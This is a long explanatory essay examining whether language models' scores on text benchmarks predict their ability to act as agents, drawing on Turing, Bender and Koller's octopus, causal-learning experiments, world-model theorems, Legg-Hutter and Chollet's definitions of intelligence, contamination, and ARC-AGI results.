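# Whether skill at generating text predicts the ability to act in the world

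## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers have mostly judged them by what they write, such as exam answers, solutions to word problems, summaries and conversation. Companies now also connect the same models to web browsers, business software and robots, where their output triggers actions. Some people expect a model that scores well on exams to act competently too, while others think the two abilities are almost unrelated. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "intelligence", "act" and especially "predict".

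### What a language model does

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, they give the model a sequence with the last token missing, and the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). Here "deserved" and "expected" should get a much higher probability than "grapes". A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the missing token more probable.

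In next-token prediction, the usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so training discourages confident mistakes most strongly. To write, the model picks a token using its predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again.

A model trained only this way continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it further on conversations, instructions and computer code. They also have people pick the best of several replies and train the model on those choices. People usually still call the result a language model.

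### Two kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In a text test, the model gets a question and gives one written answer. GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, is a well-known example. Mitchell quotes a problem in this style in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The correct answer is the total, 190. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, explains that GSM8K uses "exact match" scoring, which counts a final answer as correct only if it matches the key.

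An agent benchmark needs an environment, which is something the model can change. Bean and colleagues mention one built from real people's shopping tasks on a mock website. If the task is to buy a blue kettle for under $40, the model might start by writing a search command. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the command and returns the results page. The model then writes a click command and gets a new page, and this repeats until it places an order or stops without ordering. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. The score depends on what is in the order, so a model could write an excellent guide to buying kettles and still score zero.

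### How text came to stand for intelligence

The habit of judging machines by their writing is older than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the standard version, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

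Turing chose typed messages for his test because they drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities", and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The players may brag about their strength or heroism, but "the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations". His sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum. The best-known test of machine intelligence therefore left out action by design, and Turing did not argue that a machine that converses well would also act well.

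Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. This came true, but later than he predicted. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 five-minute games in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy, slangy young person, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they took it for the human 36% of the time, so they were right 64% of the time, still within Turing's 70% limit. They took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

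Later results are mixed. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges finished 36 games in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the machine, with 17 right answers, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could with a model of the GPT-4 generation, and only one participant misidentified it. The rules and the model both differed, so this does not overturn Jones and Bergen's result, but it shows how much "passing" depends on the set-up. What interrogators ask also matters. A pass in Jones and Bergen's games is good evidence that a model can sound like a person for five minutes, but 61% of the games included small talk and only 12% included any probing of knowledge or reasoning.

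Two models from OpenAI made text look like a general measure of ability. The company announced one of them, GPT-2, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word on 8 million web pages, yet it began to answer questions, summarise and translate. OpenAI's explanation was that varied web text already contains demonstrations of many tasks, so a program that predicts such text well has to learn some of them. The results were rough, and GPT-2 sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

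GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its developers, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), gave it each task as plain text, often with 10 to 100 worked examples before the question, and changed none of its parameters. It scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, level with the best systems trained specially for it. One model could now attempt almost any written test, and researchers gave it many. Brown, Mann and colleagues also raised the problem of action in their discussion of limitations. They suggest that a useful assistant may be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions", and they note that a model trained on text has no experience of physical interaction.

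### The sceptic's two claims

Sceptics make two claims, often together. The intelligence claim is that fluent use of existing writing is not general intelligence, however good the writing. The action claim is that a system's scores on text tasks do not help predict what it can do outside a chat window.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the intelligence claim in a 2022 essay that Mitchell quotes: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". A robotics group makes the same claim in Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, which describes language models as sophisticated "calculators" for words. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they take general intelligence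 to mean breadth across many domains with depth in them. It does not require perfection or a human-like mind, and no individual person masters everything either. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that a model has no body by citing Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

The answer depends largely on how one defines intelligence, and there are several formal definitions. LeCun and Browning wrote about systems "trained on language alone", but developers now add other kinds of training, so their claim could be true and still not apply to the models in use.

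Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward), holds both claims and connects them. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen". Acting requires knowing what an action will lead to, and in Sutton's view one learns that by acting and seeing the result. He also said that a model has no goal, so nothing makes one output better than another. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that imitation might give a model a reasonable starting point that trial and reward could then improve, and he pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he denied that this carries over to the physical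 world, whose workings he thinks have to be learned from experience. That is an empirical claim, and results from agents are direct evidence about it.

The claim about intelligence and the claim about action can each be true without the other. A thermostat senses its surroundings and acts on them, and Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Agents That Matter* that it counts as an agent under the traditional definition in AI, though nobody credits it with general intelligence. Chen and colleagues hold that greater autonomy does not add to a system's intelligence. Even if they are right about intelligence, it remains open whether skill at generating text predicts the ability to act.

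### What would make a score evidence

Psychologists faced this kind of problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a personality trait directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a mathematics benchmark. The kiwi problem shows how score and ability can differ. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse. Part of those models' original score had therefore come from something other than arithmetic reasoning.

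Predictive validity is whether a score forecasts performance on something outside the test. A test may have it but lack construct validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. A vocabulary quiz, for example, might forecast who will do well at law school without containing any law. The intelligence claim concerns construct validity and the action claim concerns predictive validity, but evidence for the first is often offered as if it proved the second. Mitchell writes that benchmark results rarely predict real-world ability, and cites models that had memorised the questions or did worse when questions were reworded. These cases are good reasons to think a score overstates a skill, but they don't show whether models with higher scores also do better at real work.

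Benchmark builders have done little to find out whether skill at generating text predicts the ability to act in the world. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% included any comparison with a more realistic setting. The benchmark papers date from 2018 to 2024, so these figures describe the tests that language models' reputation rests on better than they describe the newest agent benchmarks.

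### Three meanings of "predict"

"Text scores predict the ability to act" can mean at least three things. The ranking claim is that text scores rank models in the same order as their ability to act does. The level claim is that a given text score implies a given level of action, so one could estimate from a 90% exam score how much of a job a model will complete. The progress claim is that when text scores rise, success in action will rise later.

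Take three invented models.

| Model | Text test | Short shopping tasks | Long office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% | 1% |
| B | 75% | 50% | 3% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 8% |

The ranking claim holds because every column has the order C, B, A. The level claim fails because a text score of 90% goes with 80% on one kind of action and 8% on another, and we can't tell from the text score which to expect. Even within the shopping column, equal gains in text score don't go with equal gains in shopping score. The text score rises 15 points from A to B and again from B to C, but the shopping score rises 15 points the first time and 30 the second. Someone who had tested only A and B would have guessed a shopping score of 65% for C, rather than 80%.

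Now suppose C's developers train it on exam questions until it scores 97% on the text test, while its office score stays at 8%. C still ranks first in every column, so the ranking claim holds, but raising its text score has not made it better at acting.

Rank correlation measures how well the ranking claim holds. The common version, developed by the psychologist Charles Spearman, ranks the n models on each measure, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed orders. If B and C changed places on the shopping tasks, the value for that column would drop to 0.5. The formula uses only the ranks, not the scores, so models can perform very badly even when the rank correlation is perfect. Results from only a few models are also weak evidence, because two rankings of three models match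 by chance one time in six.

Image recognition shows the difference between rank and level. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the order of models on one dataset largely carried over to others, even to one that researchers had designed to be as unlike the original as possible, but the accuracy figures did not. For language models, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks often produce contradictory rankings, even when they are meant to test similar skills. One reason is that some models have seen more material resembling the test than others have. If text tests disagree about which model is better, the choice of text score matters a great deal when forecasting action.

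### Acting through software, people and bodies

"Acting" also needs dividing up, because a model's text can affect the world by different routes. The most direct is software, since many of the commands that programs accept are already text. Kapoor and colleagues note that a chatbot cannot act in the real world by itself but can take some actions once developers add plugins, which link it to other programs. They treat agency as a matter of degree: a system has more of it when its environment is more complex, it needs less supervision, or the model itself decides which step comes next. Formal definitions of agency differ on the details.

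A model can also act through people, who read what it wrote and then believe it, pay an invoice or change a plan. The text is already the action in these cases, so the claim that generating text is different from acting looks weakest here. Jones and Bergen describe their test as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed, and they point out that the same ability would be useful for fraud. But passing for human in a few minutes of small talk doesn't show that a system can negotiate a contract. Consistency also matters. Brown and colleagues imagined a disinformation bot whose posts are coherent 99% of the time and incoherent the other 1%, and concluded that its operator would still need a human to filter them.

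The last route to acting in the world is through a body, where a system's output has to become movement and is subject to weight, friction and breakage. Turing excluded physical action from the imitation game in 1950, and text tests still exclude it.

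## What a model can learn about acting from existing writing

In the first stage of training, developers lower the average of the −ln p penalty over all tokens, which researchers call the log-loss. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is its predicted probability given the tokens before it. The formula contains nothing about goals, actions or results. A model learns about them only as far as they help it predict text.

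The loss cannot fall to zero, because writing is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after a certain phrase people write "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. The best forecast gives each word 0.5, for an average penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. A forecast of 0.9 for tea and 0.1 for coffee has an average penalty of about 1.20. But if an earlier sentence mentions that the speaker hates coffee, a model that uses this clue can get well below 0.69. Training therefore favours using anything in the earlier text that narrows down what comes next, which can include who is writing, what they want and what has just happened to them.

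The formula also counts every token equally. In a boiler repair manual of 10,000 tokens, one token might be the word "left" in an instruction to turn a valve. If a model raises the probability it gives that token from 0.5 to 0.99, its average loss falls by only about 0.00007, even though the repair depends on turning the valve in the correct direction. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still be wrong about the few tokens that determine whether an action succeeds.

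### Predicting what people will write

Most writing comes from people who are trying to achieve something. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a writer as someone who has beliefs about the world and desires for how it should be, forms an intention to communicate, and puts it into words. The model receives only the words, but it can predict the rest of a document better if it infers the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a text that sets out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient probably comes from someone with other unusual beliefs about vegetables.

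Andreas tried this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles, each by a single author, without labeling the authors. About a third of the new articles it generated fitted the first kind of author and a third the second, so the network had learned to keep to one point of view within an article. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal activity at the fifth token. Setting the network's starting state to the average state for the first kind of author made it write like that kind 89% of the time.

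Andreas recounts a similar result with real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

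These experiments show that a model can pick up a writer's attitude from text alone, and that this attitude affects what the model writes. But an opinion about a pair of trousers is much simpler than a plan. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial representations of people's beliefs and goals, and he does not regard the whole model as an agent with beliefs of its own. In one of his samples from a GPT-3 model, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them.

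Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model which learns from human writing could become more capable than the writers, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. He gives the example of a list in which each line has a product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a line by multiplying 89 and 97 to get 8,633. To predict the line from left to right, a model has to factor 8,633, which is harder, and far harder when the primes are large. Scientific papers pose a similar problem, because the researchers only had to run the experiment and report the result, while the model has to predict it.

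Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is harder than being human. Several readers objected that neither has a fixed level of difficulty. Their objection doesn't refute the narrower point that lowering the loss still requires new abilities after a model reaches human level. But real models may not acquire those abilities, because a network can first reduce its loss in many easier ways, and no existing network predicts the factors of very large numbers.

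### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

Acting well in a new situation requires knowing what an action will cause, and ordinary data often do not show this. People carrying umbrellas get rained on more often than people without them, but handing out umbrellas does not bring rain. The usual way to tell cause from correlation is to intervene by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, argued that a system which only fits observed data can never learn more than correlations.

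*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a system can learn how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments, and then run its own. The simplest environment has five variables, A to E, some of which raise or lower others, and these links change each time the task is run. The agent first gets five turns, so it can set each variable once and watch the rest. The researchers then name one variable, and the agent has to make it as high as possible.

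The agent took no actions during training and only learned to predict the moves of an expert program, which set each variable in turn, worked out the links between them and chose the best move. In every training record, variable D had no effect on variable E, even indirectly, but in the test the main influence on E ran through D. The agent found this new link through its own experiments and used it to score close to the best possible. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of simple rules such as repeating whatever had given the highest value so far or following the correlations between variables. In a version with ten variables and a signal showing which five mattered, it also experimented correctly on combinations that were absent from its training.

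The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, on a guessing game played in words. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determines the reward, but the player is not told which. The player changes an object to make it unique in one property, picks it up and learns whether that earns a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three properties ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could solve new games in which the third did, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The test was favourable because Lampinen and colleagues had selected the examples for good performance on the two familiar properties.

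The results depend on three conditions: the training material contains experiments and their outcomes, the agent can run its own experiments when it acts, and the problem is small. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with practice to do better than models that only read. They answer Pearl by arguing that experimental results do not become mere observations when someone reads about them. Scientific articles and accounts of fixing software are full of interventions, results and explanations. This is a good answer to the claim that text can teach only correlations, but much writing leaves out the failed attempts that the expert's records included.

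### The octopus argument

The best-known case against learning from text alone is a thought experiment about an octopus. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and, over time, learns to predict one speaker's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it cannot tell what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!" When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help.

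Bender and Koller's argument starts from a definition of meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which always concerns something outside language. One can accept this definition and still doubt that useful action requires meaning in this sense. Bender and Koller themselves write that if programs trained on separate collections of text in two languages learned to translate accurately enough, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. Actions such as booking a flight might not require it either.

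Bender and Koller's next premise is that a language model's training data contain only form, the words or symbols themselves. They compare the model to a system that has read all the Java code on GitHub without seeing any program run, and say it would be absurd to expect it to work out what a program outputs. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which list inputs with the outputs a program should give. Bender and Koller agree that these tests supply part of what is missing, but add that developers would have to equip the learner to recognise them. The records of experiments that Lampinen and colleagues describe also contain more than form in this sense. The premise fits current models even less well, since developers also train them on images, people's ratings and the outcomes of actions, but Bender and Koller restricted their claim to systems trained only to predict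 strings of text.

The Amazon network is evidence against the central premise, that nobody can recover what speakers intend from form alone. A reviewer's wish to praise or criticise a product is a communicative intention, and the network tracked it without seeing a rating. But this does not show that a model can recognise the objects that words refer to. The octopus could have a neuron for "coconut" that responds in all the right sentences and still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit. A robot would face the same problem, because it has to find the physical object. The problem is smaller in software, where a file's name is text, so a model that writes the right name in a command has picked out the right file.

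Finally, Bender and Koller argue that people keep saying new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a good predictor stores pairs instead of learning general methods. The agent that found the link from D to E had learned a method, although in a tiny world. Bender and Koller also gave the bear message to GPT-2, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" A sensible reply from a later model would not refute their argument, because people have written plenty about bears. A better test would be a task that few people have described, with a checkable outcome.

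### Inherited knowledge and first-hand experience

Other critics focus more on what kind of thing a language model is than on meaning. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print, libraries and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model condenses a huge body of writing into something people can query and rearrange. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier job applicants.

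The authors contrast this with how people and animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. They accept that a machine could do all this some day, but deny that more data and computing power will enable large models to do so. In a later paper, *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that anyone who expects large models to develop into agents with their own motives misunderstands what kind of thing these models are.

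Comparing models to libraries explains well where their knowledge comes from. The comparison is less useful for predicting whether models can act, because something can both transmit culture and act, as a schoolteacher does. Farrell and colleagues do make one testable prediction, that models will be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Much real work mixes the two. Booking travel, for example, may involve a familiar procedure on an unfamiliar website, and it is unclear in advance which will matter more.

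In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it is unlikely to take a system beyond people in many important fields. A system that had learned only from the writing of 300 years ago would reason about physics in Newton's terms. People moved past Newton by running experiments. Silver and Sutton write that without a similar connection to the world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

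They also argue that the way a model is rewarded can limit what it learns. Developers often have an expert judge a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can teach the model only what the expert already appreciates. But if people bake the cake and report how it tasted, the model can discover a recipe the expert would have rejected.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more, with software that checked each step. AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had proved. This supports the view that experience can take a system beyond its human material. But AlphaProof began with that material, so it is little evidence against the usefulness of existing text as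 a starting point. Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well, because software can immediately check whether a proof is correct. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier programs mastered games and simulations but did not go on to solve open-ended problems whose rewards are hard to define. Developers now use some training of the kind Silver and Sutton recommend. In *MetaExp* (2026), for instance, a model maintains a collection of written skills and revises it after feedback on its tasks.

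### When a model takes its own output as evidence

Even perfect records of an expert at work can mislead a model that uses them to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every opened box in the records contains a prize. A model trained on these records will correctly predict a prize when the expert opens a box. But if the model chooses a box itself without knowing where the prize is, it will still predict a prize, and may find the frog.

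Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of 50% and picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model's random choice is not evidence, so the probability of a prize is still 50%.

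This mistake can persist even when results contradict it. The researchers also describe a game with five levers, where one lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows the best lever and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert without knowing which lever is best starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and gets nothing.

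If the model treats its own pull of lever 3 as though the expert had made it, then for each lever that could be best, it multiplies the chance that the expert would pull lever 3 by the chance that the pull would yield nothing. The product is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 if lever 3 is best, and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 if any one of the other four is. The failed pull therefore raises the probability that lever 3 is best to 0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or 33%. If the model counts only the result, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the estimate falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%. The gap between the two estimates widens if the model keeps pulling lever 3 and getting nothing.

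| Failed pulls of lever 3 | Estimate if the model's own pulls count as evidence | Estimate if only results count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

A higher estimate also makes the model more likely to pull lever 3 again. In one simulation by Ortega and colleagues, a model making this mistake pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although lever 1 was the best, and received only five payouts. One of the three runs with the mistake settled on the right lever, while all three runs without it ended up mostly pulling lever 1.

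The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which researchers write as do(a), and to learn only from what follows them. The calculation then omits the factor for how likely the expert was to choose that action. A neural network has no such factor to delete, so the researchers propose a form of training in which the learner acts and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The learner's penalty is −ln of the probability it had given to the expert's action. This requires an expert who can respond during training, because once the learner does something different from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. In 2021 the researchers described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

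A language model faces the same difficulty because every token it writes becomes part of the input for its next prediction. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. In a long task, an early guess that the model treats as fact can affect every later step. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the environment supplies enough information, and a clear error message from a program may be enough. They expect trouble where the feedback is vague and the model cannot gather more information.

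The success of Lampinen and colleagues is consistent with this, because their expert had no private knowledge. It discovered the links by experiment, and the record included every experiment, so it also contained the reasons for the expert's later moves. The expert with the boxes knew something that the record left out. Existing writing contains both kinds of record. A detailed account of tracking down a software fault resembles the first, and a specialist's finished answer resembles the second.

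### World models

Both sides of this debate often argue about whether language models contain a "world model", an internal way of predicting what will happen. In reinforcement learning, the term refers specifically to an estimate of the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain such a model.

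Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities, at least two actions and some route from every state to every other. The agent can see the current state. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every one of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, so an agent with δ = 0.1 does at least 90% as well as possible. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

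|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101. Agents that can handle longer sequences must therefore contain more accurate models.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of goals. For example, a door might open on some unknown share of pushes. If the agent first moves left, it succeeds only if the door opens at most 60 times in 100 pushes, and if it first moves right, it succeeds only if the door opens more than 60 times. A competent agent chooses the likelier of the two. Repeating the offer with other numbers shows where the agent switches sides. If it switches at around 70, we can infer that the door opens on about 70% of pushes, even if the agent never states this figure.

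The result does not extend to every kind of agent. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Requiring near-optimal success on every goal may be stricter than necessary, though. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance was good. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can see only part of their environment.

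Sutton claims that language models cannot predict what will happen. Researchers can test this by checking whether an agent built on a language model reliably reaches many different goals that each take many steps. If it does, its behaviour must contain information about what its actions lead to, whatever its developers trained it on.

But a system can contain a world model without being a capable agent. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can say exactly what position any legal move produces, but will lose to almost any club player. In principle, an agent could use an accurate model to find good actions for any well-defined goal, but it would also need a way to search through possible plans and enough time to do so. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may learn a world model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. They also point out that their theorem shows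 only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Another difficulty is that much of what language models learn from text is general. A model may have learned how booking systems usually work, but not that a particular one logs users out after five minutes or that another customer has just taken the last seat. Earlier writing can't include the news about the seat, so the agent has to check what is still available.

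## Whether scores on text tests measure general intelligence

A model taking a text test cannot check anything, and its answer to one question doesn't affect the next. Whether scores on such tests can measure general intelligence depends partly on what intelligence is. Two formal definitions have been influential in AI research, and text tests don't fully measure intelligence under either, for different reasons.

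### Achieving goals and acquiring skills

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a chess opponent or a website. The intelligence of an agent π is

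Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other has an intelligence of 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and 1.0 in the other has an intelligence of about 0.081, although its unweighted average is higher.

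Nobody can calculate the real sum, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program. Under the definition, an exam question is an environment that ends after a single action. The sum also includes environments in which an early action determines what the agent can do later, and exam marks don't measure V in those. The sceptic's two claims are then nearly the same, because a model that could not act would lack most of what the definition counts as intelligence.

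François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can get almost any level of skill at one task by supplying enough training data or by building the solution into the program. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence on one task is

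(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its overall intelligence is an average over many tasks. If one person plays a card game well after 10 games and another needs 1,000 to reach the same level, a test of their play would give them equal marks. On Chollet's definition the quicker learner did better, provided both started with the same knowledge.

Chollet's definition of intelligence, which weighs skill against the experience used to acquire it, makes a language model's exam score hard to interpret. The model has read more than any person could, and its developers rarely publish the full training data, so the amount of relevant experience is large and unknown. A text test could still measure intelligence in Chollet's sense if its questions were truly new to the model.

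### Test questions in the training data

Many test questions appear in models' training data. Benchmark builders usually publish their questions and answers, other people copy them onto websites and into discussions, and developers collect that text for training. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may produce the right answer from memory.

Developers can look for long runs of words that occur in both the test and the training data. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They instead scored GPT-3 again on only the questions without overlaps, and the results hardly changed on most tests. Such searches miss paraphrased or translated questions.

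Another check is to write new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some model families scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did only slightly worse. Memorised questions had inflated some scores but did not account for most of them.

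Scores can also be misleading for reasons other than contamination. Kearns cites errors in answer keys, and companies that distorted a popular leaderboard by publishing only their better results.

A developer can also train a model on thousands of problems that resemble a test without copying it. A search for wording shared by the test and the training data would find nothing, and the model would have acquired a real skill. That skill counts fully toward intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition, however the model acquired it, but under Chollet's it counts for less the more the model practised. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the organisers of a contest built around Chollet's definition, concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by how much of a subject their knowledge covered.

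### Puzzles with hidden answers

Chollet designed the contest's puzzles, the ARC-AGI series, to reduce the advantage of prior knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry instead of school subjects, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret.

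In 2025 the winning entry solved 24.03% of the secret puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second edition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed 85%. The entries run offline, so they cannot look anything up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that system, several copies of an open language model each write small programs meant to turn the example inputs into the example outputs, and a further step inspects and revises their answers.

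The systems cannot have earned these scores by recalling published answers, because nobody had published them. The scores are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because contestants had a long time to study the format and practise on public puzzles. Frieder attributes the high scores to many design and training choices working together, so some of the intelligence behind them was the engineers'. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. If a network that small can solve a third of the puzzles, a similar score from a language model is not enough to show that its ability is general.

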